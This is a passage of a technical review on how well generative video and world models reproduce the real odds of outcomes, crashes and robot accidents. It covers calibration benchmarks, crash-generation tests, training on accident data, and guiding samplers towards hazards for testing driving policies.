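The improvement has a drawback, since a third of the videos at a scale of 1.0 had no readable result. The distance was computed only from the readable videos, so it describes the whole batch only if the unreadable ones would have shown the same mix of outcomes. That is plausible for dice but more doubtful for traffic, where a collision is harder to render than an empty road and may produce more of the unreadable videos.

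### Coverage and calibration

*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) separates calibration from coverage, the share of possible outcomes that appear at least once. Half of its 50 scenarios, such as coin tosses and spinners, have known odds and measure calibration. For the other half, such as bowling a ball or flipping a bottle, the researchers could list the possible results but not their probabilities, so these scenarios measure only coverage.

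Eleven models generated 50 rollouts of each scenario. Their average distance from the true odds was 0.31, ranging from 0.21 for Cosmos 3 Super to 0.43 for HappyHorse. Outcomes drawn from the true odds would have given an average of 0.08 with the same numbers of readable videos. Coverage ranged from 42% for Veo 3.1 Fast to 72% for LTX-2.3, an open model from Lightricks.

These averages leave out any scenario in which a model produced fewer than 20 readable videos. LTX-2.3 produced enough in only 6 of the 25 calibration scenarios. Rankings also depend on how unreadable videos are treated. Cosmos 3 Super has the smallest distance here, but it came second to last in CaliBench's overall score, which counts unreadable videos as errors. The automated labels are also less reliable than CaliBench's. They agreed with a panel of human raters on 81% of the 888 videos for which both gave a clear answer.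 Random labelling errors would make lopsided outcomes look more even, so they can't explain the gap in scenarios with even odds, but systematic errors could account for some of it.

Four of the models also generated 100 rollouts per scenario. Coverage kept rising for three of the four, while the distance from the true odds hardly changed. Coverage cannot fall as rollouts are added, because an outcome that has appeared once always counts as covered. An outcome that a model gives a 2% probability has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 50 rollouts and an 87% chance in 100.

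Calibration doesn't improve in the same way, because additional rollouts bring the observed frequencies closer to the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a model makes a fair coin land on heads 80% of the time. Ten videos might show seven heads or nine, but a thousand will show about 800, so the error settles near 30 percentage points. A tester who runs more rollouts is likely to discover more kinds of accident, but the estimate of how often each kind happens in reality keeps the model's bias.

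### Causes and irrelevant details

A calibrated model's probabilities should change when the physical situation changes and stay the same when it doesn't. Pu and colleagues tested this with pairs of scenes. In one pair, a hand lets go of a pencil that stands either upright or leaning to the left. The upright pencil should fall left half the time and the leaning one always. In readable videos from Alibaba's Wan2.2, the upright pencil fell left 33% of the time and the leaning one 59%. That is an increase of 26 percentage points, about half the 50-point increase there should have been.

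In other pairs, the researchers changed an irrelevant detail, for example by adding a sign to a Galton board that suggested an outcome. The sign wouldn't affect a real ball, but it considerably changed the results of several models. Across eight pairs of scenes, models reacted too little to causes and too much to irrelevant details, though not every model did so in every pair.

Such errors would matter most when a tester compares two actions. A car approaching the van at 15 metres per second has less time to stop than one approaching at 8. If speed affected a driving model's outcomes as weakly as the tilt of a pencil affects Wan2.2's, its rollouts would understate the benefit of slowing down, even if its average collision rate were correct. PAWBench contains no driving scenes, so whether driving models share this fault is an open question.

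### Attempts to correct the odds

The same team tried to correct the frequencies through the prompt, the starting noise and the training data.

In the first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted an outcome from the opening image before each rollout and wrote a prompt requesting it. This worsened calibration for all four video models tested. GPT-5.5's choices were further from the true odds (0.44) than the videos generated without its help. The researchers then wrote the requests themselves in the correct proportions, such as 25 heads and 25 tails. The average distance fell for every model, in the best case from 0.24 to 0.11, although the models produced the requested outcome only 38% to 58% of the time. This method requires knowing the true odds in advance, so it can't help a tester who generates rollouts to find them.

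The second attempt changed how the sampler draws its starting noise, which is normally independent for each clip. The researchers drew five noise arrays at a time, subtracted their average from each, and multiplied the results by √(5/4) to restore the usual variance. Each array is still ordinary random noise on its own, but the five tend to point away from each other. Average coverage rose for all three models in this test, for example from 55% to 64% for Cosmos 3 Super. Each clip still has the same probabilities as before, so the method helps a small batch cover more of the outcomes the model can already produce but doesn't correct the model's bias. Average calibration improved slightly for two models and more for LTX-2.3, whose averages come from only six and eight scenarios.

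Fine-tuning changes the model. The researchers fine-tuned five versions of Wan2.2 on clips of falling pencils, varying the share that fell to the left, and generated 50 videos per scene with each version. The table excludes unreadable videos.

| Left falls in training | Upright pencil: left / right | Leaning pencil: left / right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 36 | 1 / 35 |
| 20% | 12 / 25 | 17 / 17 |
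| 50% | 25 / 9 | 30 / 7 |
| 80% | 48 / 1 | 50 / 0 |
| 100% | 45 / 0 | 48 / 0 |
| Correct result | half left | all left |

The training data affected how often the pencil fell left, but in the same way in both scenes. No version of the model got both scenes right, because each had learned how often pencils fall left in general but very little about how the fall depends on the tilt. Adding crash footage to a driving model's training data might similarly make the model generate more crashes everywhere, including in situations where they are very unlikely. However, the experiment used one model and only 200 different source videos, and a model trained on a larger and more varied dataset might learn the dependence better.

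### One recorded future per situation

Nobody knows the true odds that the car ahead will brake at a particular place and moment. The same combination of street, traffic and drivers' intentions never recurs, so a recording contains only one outcome per situation. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that one outcome per situation is enough to test whether generated futures occur as often as real ones, provided there are many situations. Weather forecasters have long used the same method.

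Suppose a recording shows one car following another, and a model generates 16 continuations of its first two seconds. Measuring the gap to the car ahead after four seconds, both in each continuation and in the real recording, gives 17 numbers. If the model is calibrated, all 17 are independent draws from the same distribution, so the real one can be told apart only by its label.

Now sort the 17 gaps from smallest to largest. Since nothing but the label distinguishes the real gap, it is equally likely to be in any of the 17 positions, so each has a probability of 1/17. The real gap is the smallest with probability 1/17 and the largest with probability 1/17. It therefore lies outside the range of all 16 samples with probability

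2/17 ≈ 11.8%

or 2/(K + 1) for K samples. The argument never uses the shape of the distribution. In one street the gap may be almost certain and in another it may vary by 30 metres, but the real value's position is uniform in both. The researchers can therefore pool the positions from all their recordings and check whether each position occurs equally often. When two values are exactly equal, they have to break the tie at random, because otherwise even a perfect model would fail.

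The test used 200 recordings from Argoverse 2, a public dataset of driving in American cities. Eleven models, seven of them built for driving, each generated 16 six-second continuations of every recording, for a total of 35,200 videos. A program measured the gap to the car ahead, the positions of oncoming cars and cars in the next lane, and the distance the ego vehicle travelled. Its median error for the gap was 1.3 metres. The researchers first passed each real video through the model's own autoencoder to avoid mistaking compression artefacts for errors in the model. They also chose their main analysis before measuring any test clip. As a check, they treated one generated clip in each set as the real future, and its rank among the others was close to uniformly distributed for every model.

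All eleven models failed, with the real outcome outside the range of all 16 samples in 28% of cases for the best model, Orbis 2, and 61% for the worst, DriveLaW-Video. In one recording the car ahead braked, but it braked in none of the 16 futures from Orbis 2. In another, the real gap shrank to 10.2 metres after four seconds, while 16 futures from another model, Epona, put the other car 20.7 to 31.9 metres ahead. The researchers picked both examples to illustrate the failure, but the evidence for it is how often such misses happened across the 200 recordings. A single miss proves little, because the real gap would fall below all 16 samples from even a calibrated model in one of every 17 recordings on average.

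The outside rate depends on the number of samples. With only two samples per recording, the real outcome should lie outside them two thirds of the time, and the models exceeded that by only 11% to 32%. With 16 samples, they exceeded the expected rate by a factor of 2.4 to 5.2. Liu and colleagues therefore also report a spread ratio, which doesn't depend on the number of samples:

spread ratio = average distance between two samples / average distance between a sample and reality

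A calibrated model has a ratio of 1, because what happens is then like another sample from the model. The eleven models had ratios from 0.36 to 0.79, so the futures they generated were closer to each other than to what happened.

Uniform positions would not have proved that a model is good, because a forecaster that ignored the video and drew 16 gaps at random from similar recordings would also produce uniform positions when pooled. Opposite errors in different kinds of scene can also cancel out in the pooled positions. The researchers therefore compared each model's overall accuracy with that of a forecast that ignores the scene. Orbis 2's error was 56% lower than that forecast's, and eight other models also had lower error. The remaining two, Vista and VaViM, were less accurate than the forecast.

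### Narrow spread and shifted centre

The real outcome can fall outside the sampled futures because the samples are too close together or because they are shifted to one side. If they are centred correctly but too narrow, the misses occur on both sides, as with Orbis 2. If they are shifted, most misses occur on one side, as with Epona and DrivingWorld, which put the car ahead too far away, and VaViM, Vista and Wan2.1-VACE, which put it too close.

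The two faults affect the estimated risk differently. Suppose the real gap after four seconds follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, and a gap below 5 metres is dangerous.

| Distribution of the gap | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability of a gap below 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 20 m | 5 m | 1 in 740 |
| Model too narrow | 20 m | 3.2 m | about 1 in 700,000 |
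| Model shifted away | 25 m | 5 m | about 1 in 32,000 |
| Model shifted closer | 15 m | 5 m | 1 in 44 |

The narrow model has a spread ratio of 0.76, the same as Orbis 2. Most of its rollouts would look reasonable, but it makes the dangerous gap about a thousand times too rare, and unusually large gaps too rare as well. A shift instead raises the probability of one extreme and lowers that of the other, so a shifted model can exaggerate the danger.

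Narrow and shifted models also need different remedies. Weaker guidance may help a narrow model produce more varied samples, but added variety doesn't remove a shift if the samples are still centred in the wrong place. In DriveOddsBench the largest shifts were in the ego vehicle's motion, and for five models they reached full size within 0.8 seconds. Those models were starting the car at the wrong speed, which a developer might be able to correct without changing how the model represents other drivers.

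### From common outcomes to rare ones

None of the three benchmarks measures the probability of a crash. The rarest outcomes in CaliBench are the outermost bins of the Galton boards, at 1 in 1,024 each, which is thousands of times more common than a police-reported crash in eight seconds of average driving. DriveOddsBench uses real traffic, but an event that occurs in 1 in 1,000 recordings has only an 18% chance of appearing in its 200. Hard braking by the car ahead was too rare to test for nearly all the models. For at least nine of the eleven, the program also couldn't reliably measure minimum time to collision, one of the most common severity scores, because small errors in the distance become large errors in the closing speed.

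Even a model that passed all three could be badly wrong about rare events. Sixteen samples usually miss an event with a probability of 1 in 100 and almost always miss one with a probability of 1 in a million, so a rank test has little power to distinguish these probabilities. A rank also doesn't record how far the real outcome fell outside the samples, so a near miss and a crash can count the same.

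The problem isn't limited to these benchmarks. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that a forecast can be calibrated in the standard senses and still be miscalibrated for extreme events. They also discuss a limit of proper scoring rules, which give the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. No such rule can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail, because a forecast that is wrong only about extremely rare outcomes can score almost as well as the true distribution.

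Allen and colleagues propose checking whether events above a high threshold occur as often as forecast, and whether they are as severe as forecast when they do. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. A model can pass the first check and fail the second. For example, it might produce the right number of collisions but place too many in slow traffic, so that real collisions are more violent than it predicts. Both checks require a record of real extreme events, which makes them easier to apply to rainfall than to crashes.

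The failures on common outcomes don't show that every model underestimates accidents. Most models produced the green pocket too often, and a model that places the car ahead too close may predict too many collisions. A model could even be wrong about everyday traffic and right about crashes, perhaps because its developer took particular care with them, but a tester would need separate evidence for that. The training data contains many thousands of instances of ordinary braking and hardly any crashes. If a model still gets the frequency of braking wrong, the tester has no reason to trust its frequency of crashes without that evidence.

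A tester also can't get the right risk simply by correcting for the measured error. If a model's gaps vary too little, widening their spread until the spread ratio reaches 1 would work only if dangerous gaps were more extreme versions of ordinary ones, as they are on a bell curve. Many accidents begin with something that ordinary variation doesn't include, such as a driver looking at a phone or a child running out from behind a van. A tester can learn very little about how often those things happen from the spread of gaps in normal traffic.

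## Whether video models show the accident when danger is already visible

Crashes are too rare in ordinary traffic for a tester to compare their real and generated frequencies directly. An easier test is to start the model from a moment just before a crash and check whether the generated clip shows the crash. If the model leaves out even a crash that is half a second away, crash-free rollouts from calmer scenes are poor evidence of safety.

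### A hundred real crashes

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* reports such a test on dashcam footage from MM-AU, a public collection of accident videos. The test used 100 videos in which the filming car itself crashed, and started each model about 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds before impact. Each model received one still frame and the path the car went on to take, but nothing about how other road users would move. From each starting point, it generated one clip of 25 frames, or about four seconds. People who did not know which model had produced a clip then judged whether it showed a collision.

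When started half a second before impact, two existing driving models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. The researchers' own "neutral world model" did so in 86%. With 100 scenes, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5–16% for Vista and 78–92% for the neutral model, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Vista and GEM also rarely generated the collision from earlier starting points.

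A car at 10 metres per second covers 5 metres in half a second. If another driver brakes hard for that half second, at 8 metres per second squared, their car ends up only one metre short of where it would have been, so most crashes can no longer be avoided when half a second is left.

### How the generated clips leave out the crash

The researchers sorted the crash-free clips from the half-second test by what prevented the collision. Most often, for both Vista and GEM, the ego vehicle left its intended path, for example by stopping before the conflict. In many other clips, the two vehicles moved at similar speeds, so the gap never closed, or the scene froze. Together these clips made up nearly two thirds of all scenes for each model. In the remaining crash-free clips, the other road user changed speed or direction, or vanished.

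In one recording, a van crosses the ego vehicle's path and the two collide. In Vista's clip the van disappears, and in GEM's the ego vehicle stops. *StressDream* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the other vehicle disappears in a clip from a driving model without collision fine-tuning. After the same model is fine-tuned on collisions, the vehicle no longer disappears in its clip.

These errors are clearer evidence of a fault than the low collision count, because the other driver could have swerved in time but a vehicle can't vanish. The model was given the ego vehicle's path, so a clip in which that vehicle stops early shows the result of a different action. A tester who counts the clip as safe credits the policy with braking it didn't do.

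### Training on accident videos

To build the neutral model, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a general video model, on routine driving from nuScenes and on other videos from MM-AU. They also used the loss that gives extra weight to road users. They repeated turning clips five times because most driving is straight. The final mix contained 23,511 clips. About half came from MM-AU, and 9,630 (41%) showed a crash.

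A model trained this way might generate crashes where there should be none. On 50 uneventful clips from the MM-AU videos, the neutral model generated a collision in four (8%), compared with one (2%) each for Vista and GEM, but chance could explain the difference. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model generated collisions in more than 1%, and the neutral model's routine videos were about as realistic as the other models' or more so.

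The neutral model therefore does not just add crashes to all dashcam footage. But 150 clips are far too few to show that it generates collisions at the right rate. In average American driving, about one in 12 million four-second stretches contains a police-reported crash. A model that generated a false collision in 1 of 200 clips would overstate that rate about 60,000 times, yet it would have a 61% chance of producing none in 100 clips.

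### Other explanations for the gap

The models differ in more than crash footage. The neutral model had trained on videos from the same collection as the test scenes. It also used stronger guidance, with a scale that rose from 1 in the first frame to 9 in the last, compared with 2.5 for Vista and 1.5 for GEM. Its guidance exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned network and the original Stable Video Diffusion. If the fine-tuned network generates crashes more often than the original, guidance can make them even more frequent.

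The prescribed path may also reveal the crash. The neutral model receives the path as four positions, the earliest for the sixth frame. The study's timing implies about six frames per second, which puts the sixth frame 0.8 seconds after the start. When a clip starts half a second before impact, all four positions come from after the crash and may show a car that has stopped abruptly or lurched sideways. A model trained on thousands of crash clips could learn that such a path means a collision, while a model trained on safe driving could treat it as ordinary braking. This might explain some of the clips in which the ego vehicle stopped early.

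### Why 100% is not the right target

The researchers selected scenes that ended in a crash, and left out scenes that looked just as dangerous but ended safely. A calibrated model would therefore not show a collision every time. Suppose that, two seconds before a possible impact, 100 scenes have a 50% chance of a crash and 900 have a 1% chance. About 50 of the dangerous scenes and 9 of the calm ones will crash, and only those 59 enter the test. On them, a calibrated model would show a collision in

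(50 × 50% + 9 × 1%) / 59 ≈ 43%

of its rollouts. In general, the expected score is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p, where p is each scene's true crash probability and both means cover all 1,000 scenes. If the dangerous scenes have a 90% chance of a crash half a second before impact, the expected score rises to 82%.

A model that always generated a crash would score 100% at every starting point and beat the calibrated model. A high score two seconds before impact could therefore mean that a model exaggerates the risk of a crash. The low scores of Vista and GEM half a second before impact are harder to reconcile with calibration. But even at that point, a perfect model couldn't always predict the crash, because one still frame doesn't show how fast the other vehicles are moving.

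The researchers also generated only one clip per scene and starting point. Vista's 9% could mean the model has a 9% chance of showing the collision in each scene, or that it always shows the collision in nine scenes and never in the other 91. Generating more clips per scene would reveal more of the collisions only in the first case.

### Choosing between two actions

The same study tested whether the generated futures help choose between two plans for the ego vehicle. Neither plan came from a crash recording, so the path can't reveal the outcome. The model generated one clip for each plan, and a program detected the road users in it and estimated how close the ego vehicle came to them. The plan's reward covered progress and comfort, and it dropped sharply if the ego vehicle came within half a metre of a road user, especially if this happened early.

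The researchers selected 200 scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM where one policy's plan scored above 0.9 out of 1 and another's scored below 0.2. Plans chosen with Vista's clips averaged 0.637, and plans chosen with the neutral model's clips averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better plan would have averaged 0.959. Vista's clips therefore led to the better plan in roughly six of ten scenes and the neutral model's in roughly eight of ten, compared with five of ten expected from choosing at random.

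The team also drove a research van at 2 to 4 metres per second towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart as they pulled it across the road in front of or behind a parked vehicle. They took ten images from each of six trials, five from before the crossing began and five from when the driver was braking for the dummy. The choice was between driving on and braking, and the team counted the human driver's action as correct.

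| Stage | Correct action | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | Drive on | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| During the crossing | Brake | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In Vista's clips, the dummy often stayed at a constant distance although the van was supposed to be driving on. For one image taken during the crossing, the rewards based on Vista's clips were 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking, while those based on the neutral model's clips were 0.06 and 0.98. All three of the neutral model's errors came in the last image before a crossing began, so the van would have braked slightly too early.

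Images from the same trial resemble each other, so the 60 decisions amount to far fewer independent tests. In half the trials the dummy came from behind the parked vehicle, but the images where braking was the right decision were taken after it had started to cross. So the experiment doesn't show whether either model would generate a pedestrian the camera can't yet see.

The ReSim experiments of Yang and colleagues compare the same model trained with and without simulated driving to isolate the effect of adding that data. About half of the simulated clips show careful driving and half show hazardous driving, so any gain can't be attributed to the hazardous clips alone. In the hazardous clips, a careful program drives for one second, then another program drives for four seconds. The second program may turn sharply, force a lane change, or accelerate with the brakes disabled to hit the car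 ahead.

On 300 NAVSIM scenes in which one of two policies failed, each policy alone scored about 47 out of 100. Using ReSim to choose between their plans raised the score to 69.7 without the simulated clips and 74.1 with them. Using Vista's built-in reward raised it to 59.2, less than the 66.8 from averaging the two planned paths. The simulated clips helped, but ReSim had most of its advantage over Vista without them.

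### Correcting for the share of crashes in training

A model can rank two actions correctly and still greatly overstate the risk of both. Crashes made up 41% of the neutral model's training clips, far more than in real traffic. In principle, Bayes' rule can correct for this. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

odds of a crash in this scene = base odds of a crash × likelihood ratio

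The base odds describe crashes in general. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a scene like this one comes before a crash than before a safe ending. If the crash clips in training are typical of real crashes and the safe clips are typical of safe driving, the likelihood ratio is the same in training as in reality. Only the base odds differ, and a tester can replace them:

corrected odds = model's odds × (real base odds / training base odds)

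The neutral model's training base odds are 9,630 to 13,881, or 0.69. The table applies the correction, at two assumed real crash rates, to a model whose rollouts match its training mix.

| Rollouts with a collision | Corrected risk if 1 in 1,000 scenes really ends in a crash | Corrected risk if 1 in 100,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 690 | 1 in 69,000 |
| 86% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 11,000 |
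| 99% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 700 |

When the model shows a collision in nearly every rollout, a small change in that rate greatly changes the corrected risk. If the rate were 99.9% instead of 99%, the corrected risk in the middle column would rise from 12.5% to 59%. A tester would need hundreds of rollouts from the same scene to tell the two rates apart.

The correction also needs the real crash rate for scenes like the one under test, and official statistics give only the rate per mile.

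The assumption about typical clips is also doubtful for video. In the neutral model's training mix, 80% of the MM-AU clips showed a crash, while the nuScenes clips showed ordinary driving. A model could therefore learn one crash rate for footage that looks like MM-AU and another for footage that looks like nuScenes, and a single pair of base odds would not describe it. The 8% rate on uneventful MM-AU clips shows that the neutral model didn't learn an 80% rate for all footage that looks like MM-AU, but it could still have learned a somewhat higher rate for that footage than for footage that looks like nuScenes.

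Finally, the share of generated videos that show a crash may not match the share in the training mix. Stable Video Diffusion had learned from other videos before the fine-tuning, and guidance changes the odds of a crash by different amounts in different scenes. A tester would have to measure the model's crash rate on a large, representative set of scenes with known outcomes, which would also show the real crash rate.

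Yang and colleagues reduced the problem in ReSim by always supplying the planned path with simulated clips, but only half the time with NAVSIM clips. They did this partly because hazardous clips without a path could interfere with learning how skilled drivers behave. When ReSim runs without a path, it therefore relies on what it learned from real driving, and the reckless simulated driving mainly affects how it responds to a reckless plan. The rule doesn't make ReSim generate hazards caused by other people, such as a pedestrian stepping out in front of a careful driver, at the right frequency.

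### Failed actions in robot models

Robot models have a similar bias, since their training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early. They call a model's tendency to show success anyway "optimism bias", and they found it was widespread among the 12 model configurations they tested. Models that produced realistic-looking video could still have this bias.

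As in driving, correcting a model that misses failures can make it predict failures that wouldn't happen. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful demonstrations in a similar way, but carried out each altered action to see whether it failed. They then fine-tuned existing models on both the failed and the successful altered actions. In one set of simulated tasks, the share of failing actions that a model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to 30%, while the share of successful actions that it rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

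The team therefore also measured how often the model rates a successful action higher than a failing one, where guessing would give 50%. That share rose from 50% to 74%, so the model had become better at telling the two apart as well as more pessimistic. On another set of tasks, the fine-tuned model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99% of successes as failures. A driving model that predicted a crash for every plan would likewise miss no crashes, but it would be wrong about every safe plan.

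The kind of failure in the training data also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared their altered demonstrations with the same number of failures from a robot policy's own attempts. The average ratings of successes and failures differed by 0.124 with the altered demonstrations, but by only 0.014 with the policy's own failures. The altered demonstrations show what changes when different actions are taken from the same starting point. Crash videos lack this contrast because each shows one action and one outcome.

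*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, a 2025 paper on training robots inside a world model, reports that the model generated realistic failures after fine-tuning on successful demonstrations alone. For example, the robot stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. These are small deviations from success, and may be easier to generate than a collision that is missing from the training data.

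### Accidents in homes, laboratories and factories

In *ICAT*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether video models show what happens when a robot carries out a dangerous instruction. In one example, the robot drops frozen food into hot oil, which can splatter violently and catch fire. The 909 cases cover homes, laboratories and factories, and draw on 27 sources of incident reports and 61 of safety guidance. The researchers based most cases on the guidance, by having the robot do what it warns against.

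Each model received a picture of the scene and an instruction that described the action but not its consequences. For each case, it generated eight videos, and three people scored each video. A fully successful video had to keep the dangerous conditions, show the robot completing the action, and show the documented accident at about the right severity. The researchers scored each model on the best of its eight videos. In 200 of the cases, they also explicitly asked the models to show the accident.

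| Model | Full success | Cases with scene and action right | Accident shown in those cases | Accident shown on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 13.3% | 515 | 23.5% | 94.5% |
| Sora 2 | 7.4% | 387 | 17.3% | 93.0% |
| Wan2.5 | 0% | 330 | 0% | 92.0% |
| SkyReels-V2 | 0% | 283 | 0% | 84.5% |
| WoW | 0% | 242 | 0% | 84.0% |
| HunyuanVideo | 0% | 229 | 0% | 86.0% |

The last column uses a looser standard, because the accident only had to appear, but it shows that the models can generate most of these accidents. Without the request, they usually generated a harmless continuation. Two new reviewers watched 1,385 videos that had the right scene and action but an outcome score of zero, and found a different plausible hazard in only 8.5%.

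A documented accident doesn't have to happen every time. Food dropped into hot oil may splatter without catching fire, so 100% is again the wrong target. But the test is lenient because it scores the best of eight videos. If an accident has a 10% chance of following the action, a calibrated model would show it at least once in eight videos 57% of the time. The zeros are hard to explain unless nearly all the accidents are much rarer than that. The researchers didn't estimate the real probabilities, so we don't know how far the models understate the risk.

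Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 showed the accident more often when the danger was present. The researchers wrote safe versions of 72 cases by changing one condition, such as using thawed and dried food. Veo got the scene and action right in both versions of 68 pairs, and among these it showed the accident in 16 of the dangerous versions and 2 of the safe ones. Sora had 52 such pairs and showed the accident in 9 of the dangerous versions and 1 of the safe ones.

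### Refusals, rewriting and short clips

Commercial services may block or change the requests that matter most in such a test. Sora 2 refused 42% of requests, so Lai and colleagues needed 12,538 requests to collect 7,272 videos. They also reworded the prompts for 214 cases. When they used only the first eight original requests per case and counted refusals as failures, Sora's rate with the right scene and action fell from 17.3% to 16.0%. Neither figure shows what the refused requests would have produced.

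Veo 3.1 rewrites every prompt, and users can't turn this off, so its score measures the whole service, not just the network. SkyReels-V2, HunyuanVideo and WoW ran on the researchers' own machines without filters or prompt rewriting, and never showed the documented accident at the required severity. Refusals and rewriting can't explain their results, but their developers may have removed violent footage from the training data.

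Some clips may also end before the accident can happen. Veo and Sora generated eight-second videos, while the other four systems generated videos of about five seconds. In 94% of cases the danger should begin within three seconds of the action, but if the robot takes four seconds to reach the pan, a five-second clip leaves only about one second for a fire to start. The researchers did not measure how much time remained after each action.

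### Unusual tools

Accidents often involve objects that behave in ways a model has rarely seen. *TailOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how video models handle such behavior, using harmless tasks. Each of the 80 tasks had a familiar tool, two unusual tools that would work (such as a book for driving in a nail), and two that would not (such as a sponge for cutting a carrot). The prompt either described the outcome or left it open. Human raters checked whether the interaction and its result were correct, and the table shows the average share of checks passed.

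| Video model | Prompt | Familiar tool | Unusual but workable tool | Unworkable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | Outcome left open | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Veo 3.1 | Outcome described | 79% | 45% | 44% |
| Sora 2 | Outcome left open | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Sora 2 | Outcome described | 70% | 46% | 47% |

Describing the outcome barely helped. The models often reverted to a familiar pattern, such as a sponge cutting the carrot like a knife. The same two models showed the robot accidents in more than 90% of cases on request, but that test only required the accident to appear, whereas Li and colleagues also checked whether the tool behaved as it should. Fires and explosions are also common in films, while footage of a sponge failing to cut a carrot is rare. A tester who prompts for an unusual hazard may therefore get a more familiar event, and has to check how the accident happens as well as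 whether it happens.

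## Steering a generator towards a hazard on request

A tester who needs a rollout in which a pedestrian steps out from behind the parked van can steer the generator towards one instead of sampling at random until one appears. Steering means changing a generator's inputs, starting noise or sampling steps so that a chosen kind of event appears. The simplest method is to ask for the event in words. More precise methods use a numerical hazard score to guide each sampling step, search for starting noise that leads to the hazard, or aim for a future at a chosen percentile of risk.

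### Prompts and scene controls

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, gives engineers three kinds of control. They can prescribe the car's own driving, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it had yielded. They can change the layout of the scene, including the roads, the traffic lights and what other road users do. They can also describe the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a truck that blocks the road facing the wrong way.

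Waymo says the model can simulate situations that its fleet never observed. It built the model on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. The claim fits the storm experiments, in which networks that had seen no strong storms in one ocean could partly use what they had learned from storms in another. But videos may teach a model what an elephant looks like without teaching it how one reacts to an approaching car. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* pointed out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo's clips show that the model can produce such scenes, but not how often a request succeeds or how closely the generated sensor data match what sensors would record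 from a real elephant.

Scene controls fix in advance how often the hazard occurs. If an engineer places a pedestrian behind a van and scripts the pedestrian to step into the road, every rollout contains the hazard, so the rollouts test only how the policy responds.

*Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) uses text prompts to build a fixed test suite inspired by the scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. One model generates a three-dimensional object from a description, and a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, chooses where to put it in an existing scene. Because inserted objects don't quite match their background, a video world model then repairs the frames. The published suite has 300 interactive scenarios of eight types. Developers can use it to compare policies on the same hazards, but because its designers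 chose the mix of scenarios, a policy's crash rate on the suite can't be converted into a rate per mile without knowing how often such situations arise on the road.

### Guided denoising

A user can prompt for a near miss, but the prompt gives little control over how close the miss is. If a program can compute a hazard score from the rollout, the sampler can push every denoising pass towards a higher score.

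The network in a diffusion model effectively estimates the gradient of log p(x), which is the direction in which a noisy sample x becomes more probable fastest. Researchers call this gradient the model's score, although it has nothing to do with severity. Guidance adds a second gradient:

guided direction = ∇ log p(x) + λ ∇ r(x)

Here r(x) is the hazard score, which in this formula is higher for more dangerous futures, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the guidance. Adding gradients of logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so in the ideal case the sampler draws futures with a probability proportional to

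p(x) × exp(λ r(x))

An improbable future remains improbable unless its hazard score is high enough to compensate.

Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*, applied this idea to the trajectories of cars. Their model generates accelerations and turning rates, and a simple equation of motion converts these into a path, so a car can't jump sideways. At each of 100 denoising passes, the network proposes a mean μ for the slightly cleaner trajectory. An unguided sampler would draw from a bell curve around μ, but the guided one draws from a bell curve around

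μ + Σ ∇r(μ)

where Σ is the variance of the noise at that pass. The researchers also limited how far a single pass could move the mean.

Their scores measured how well the traffic obeyed rules such as a speed limit. Guidance, combined with choosing the best of several samples at the end, reduced their measure of speeding from 1.38 to 0.019. Taking three gradient steps per pass instead of one reduced it slightly further, to 0.016, but increased the mismatch with the accelerations in recorded traffic from 0.36 to 0.46.

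Two years later, Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues used guidance for the opposite purpose. Their simulator, SAFE-SIM, guides traffic towards collisions with the ego vehicle.

The strength λ determines how often the hazard appears. Suppose again that the gap to the car ahead follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, and that a gap below 5 metres is dangerous. If the hazard score is minus the gap in metres, guidance shifts the whole curve down by 25λ metres.

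| Guidance strength λ | Mean gap | Rollouts with a gap below 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 m | 1 in 740 |
| 0.2 | 15 m | 1 in 44 |
| 0.4 | 10 m | 1 in 6 |
| 0.6 | 5 m | 1 in 2 |

The model is the same in every row. In this simple case, a tester could recover the original 1 in 740 by giving each rollout an importance weight, the ratio of its normal probability to its probability under guidance. Real guided samplers apply the hazard score to a half-finished estimate of the future, so they follow the formula only approximately and these ratios are much harder to compute.

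### Forcing a particular collision

Guidance makes a collision more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, added collision guidance modelled on SAFE-SIM's to their traffic generator. The share of scenes with a collision rose only from 8.2% to 10.2%, while the share of surrounding vehicles that left the road rose from 2.3% to 6.2%. SAFE-SIM itself reached a collision rate of 25.8% on the same dataset, so other implementations of guidance can work better.

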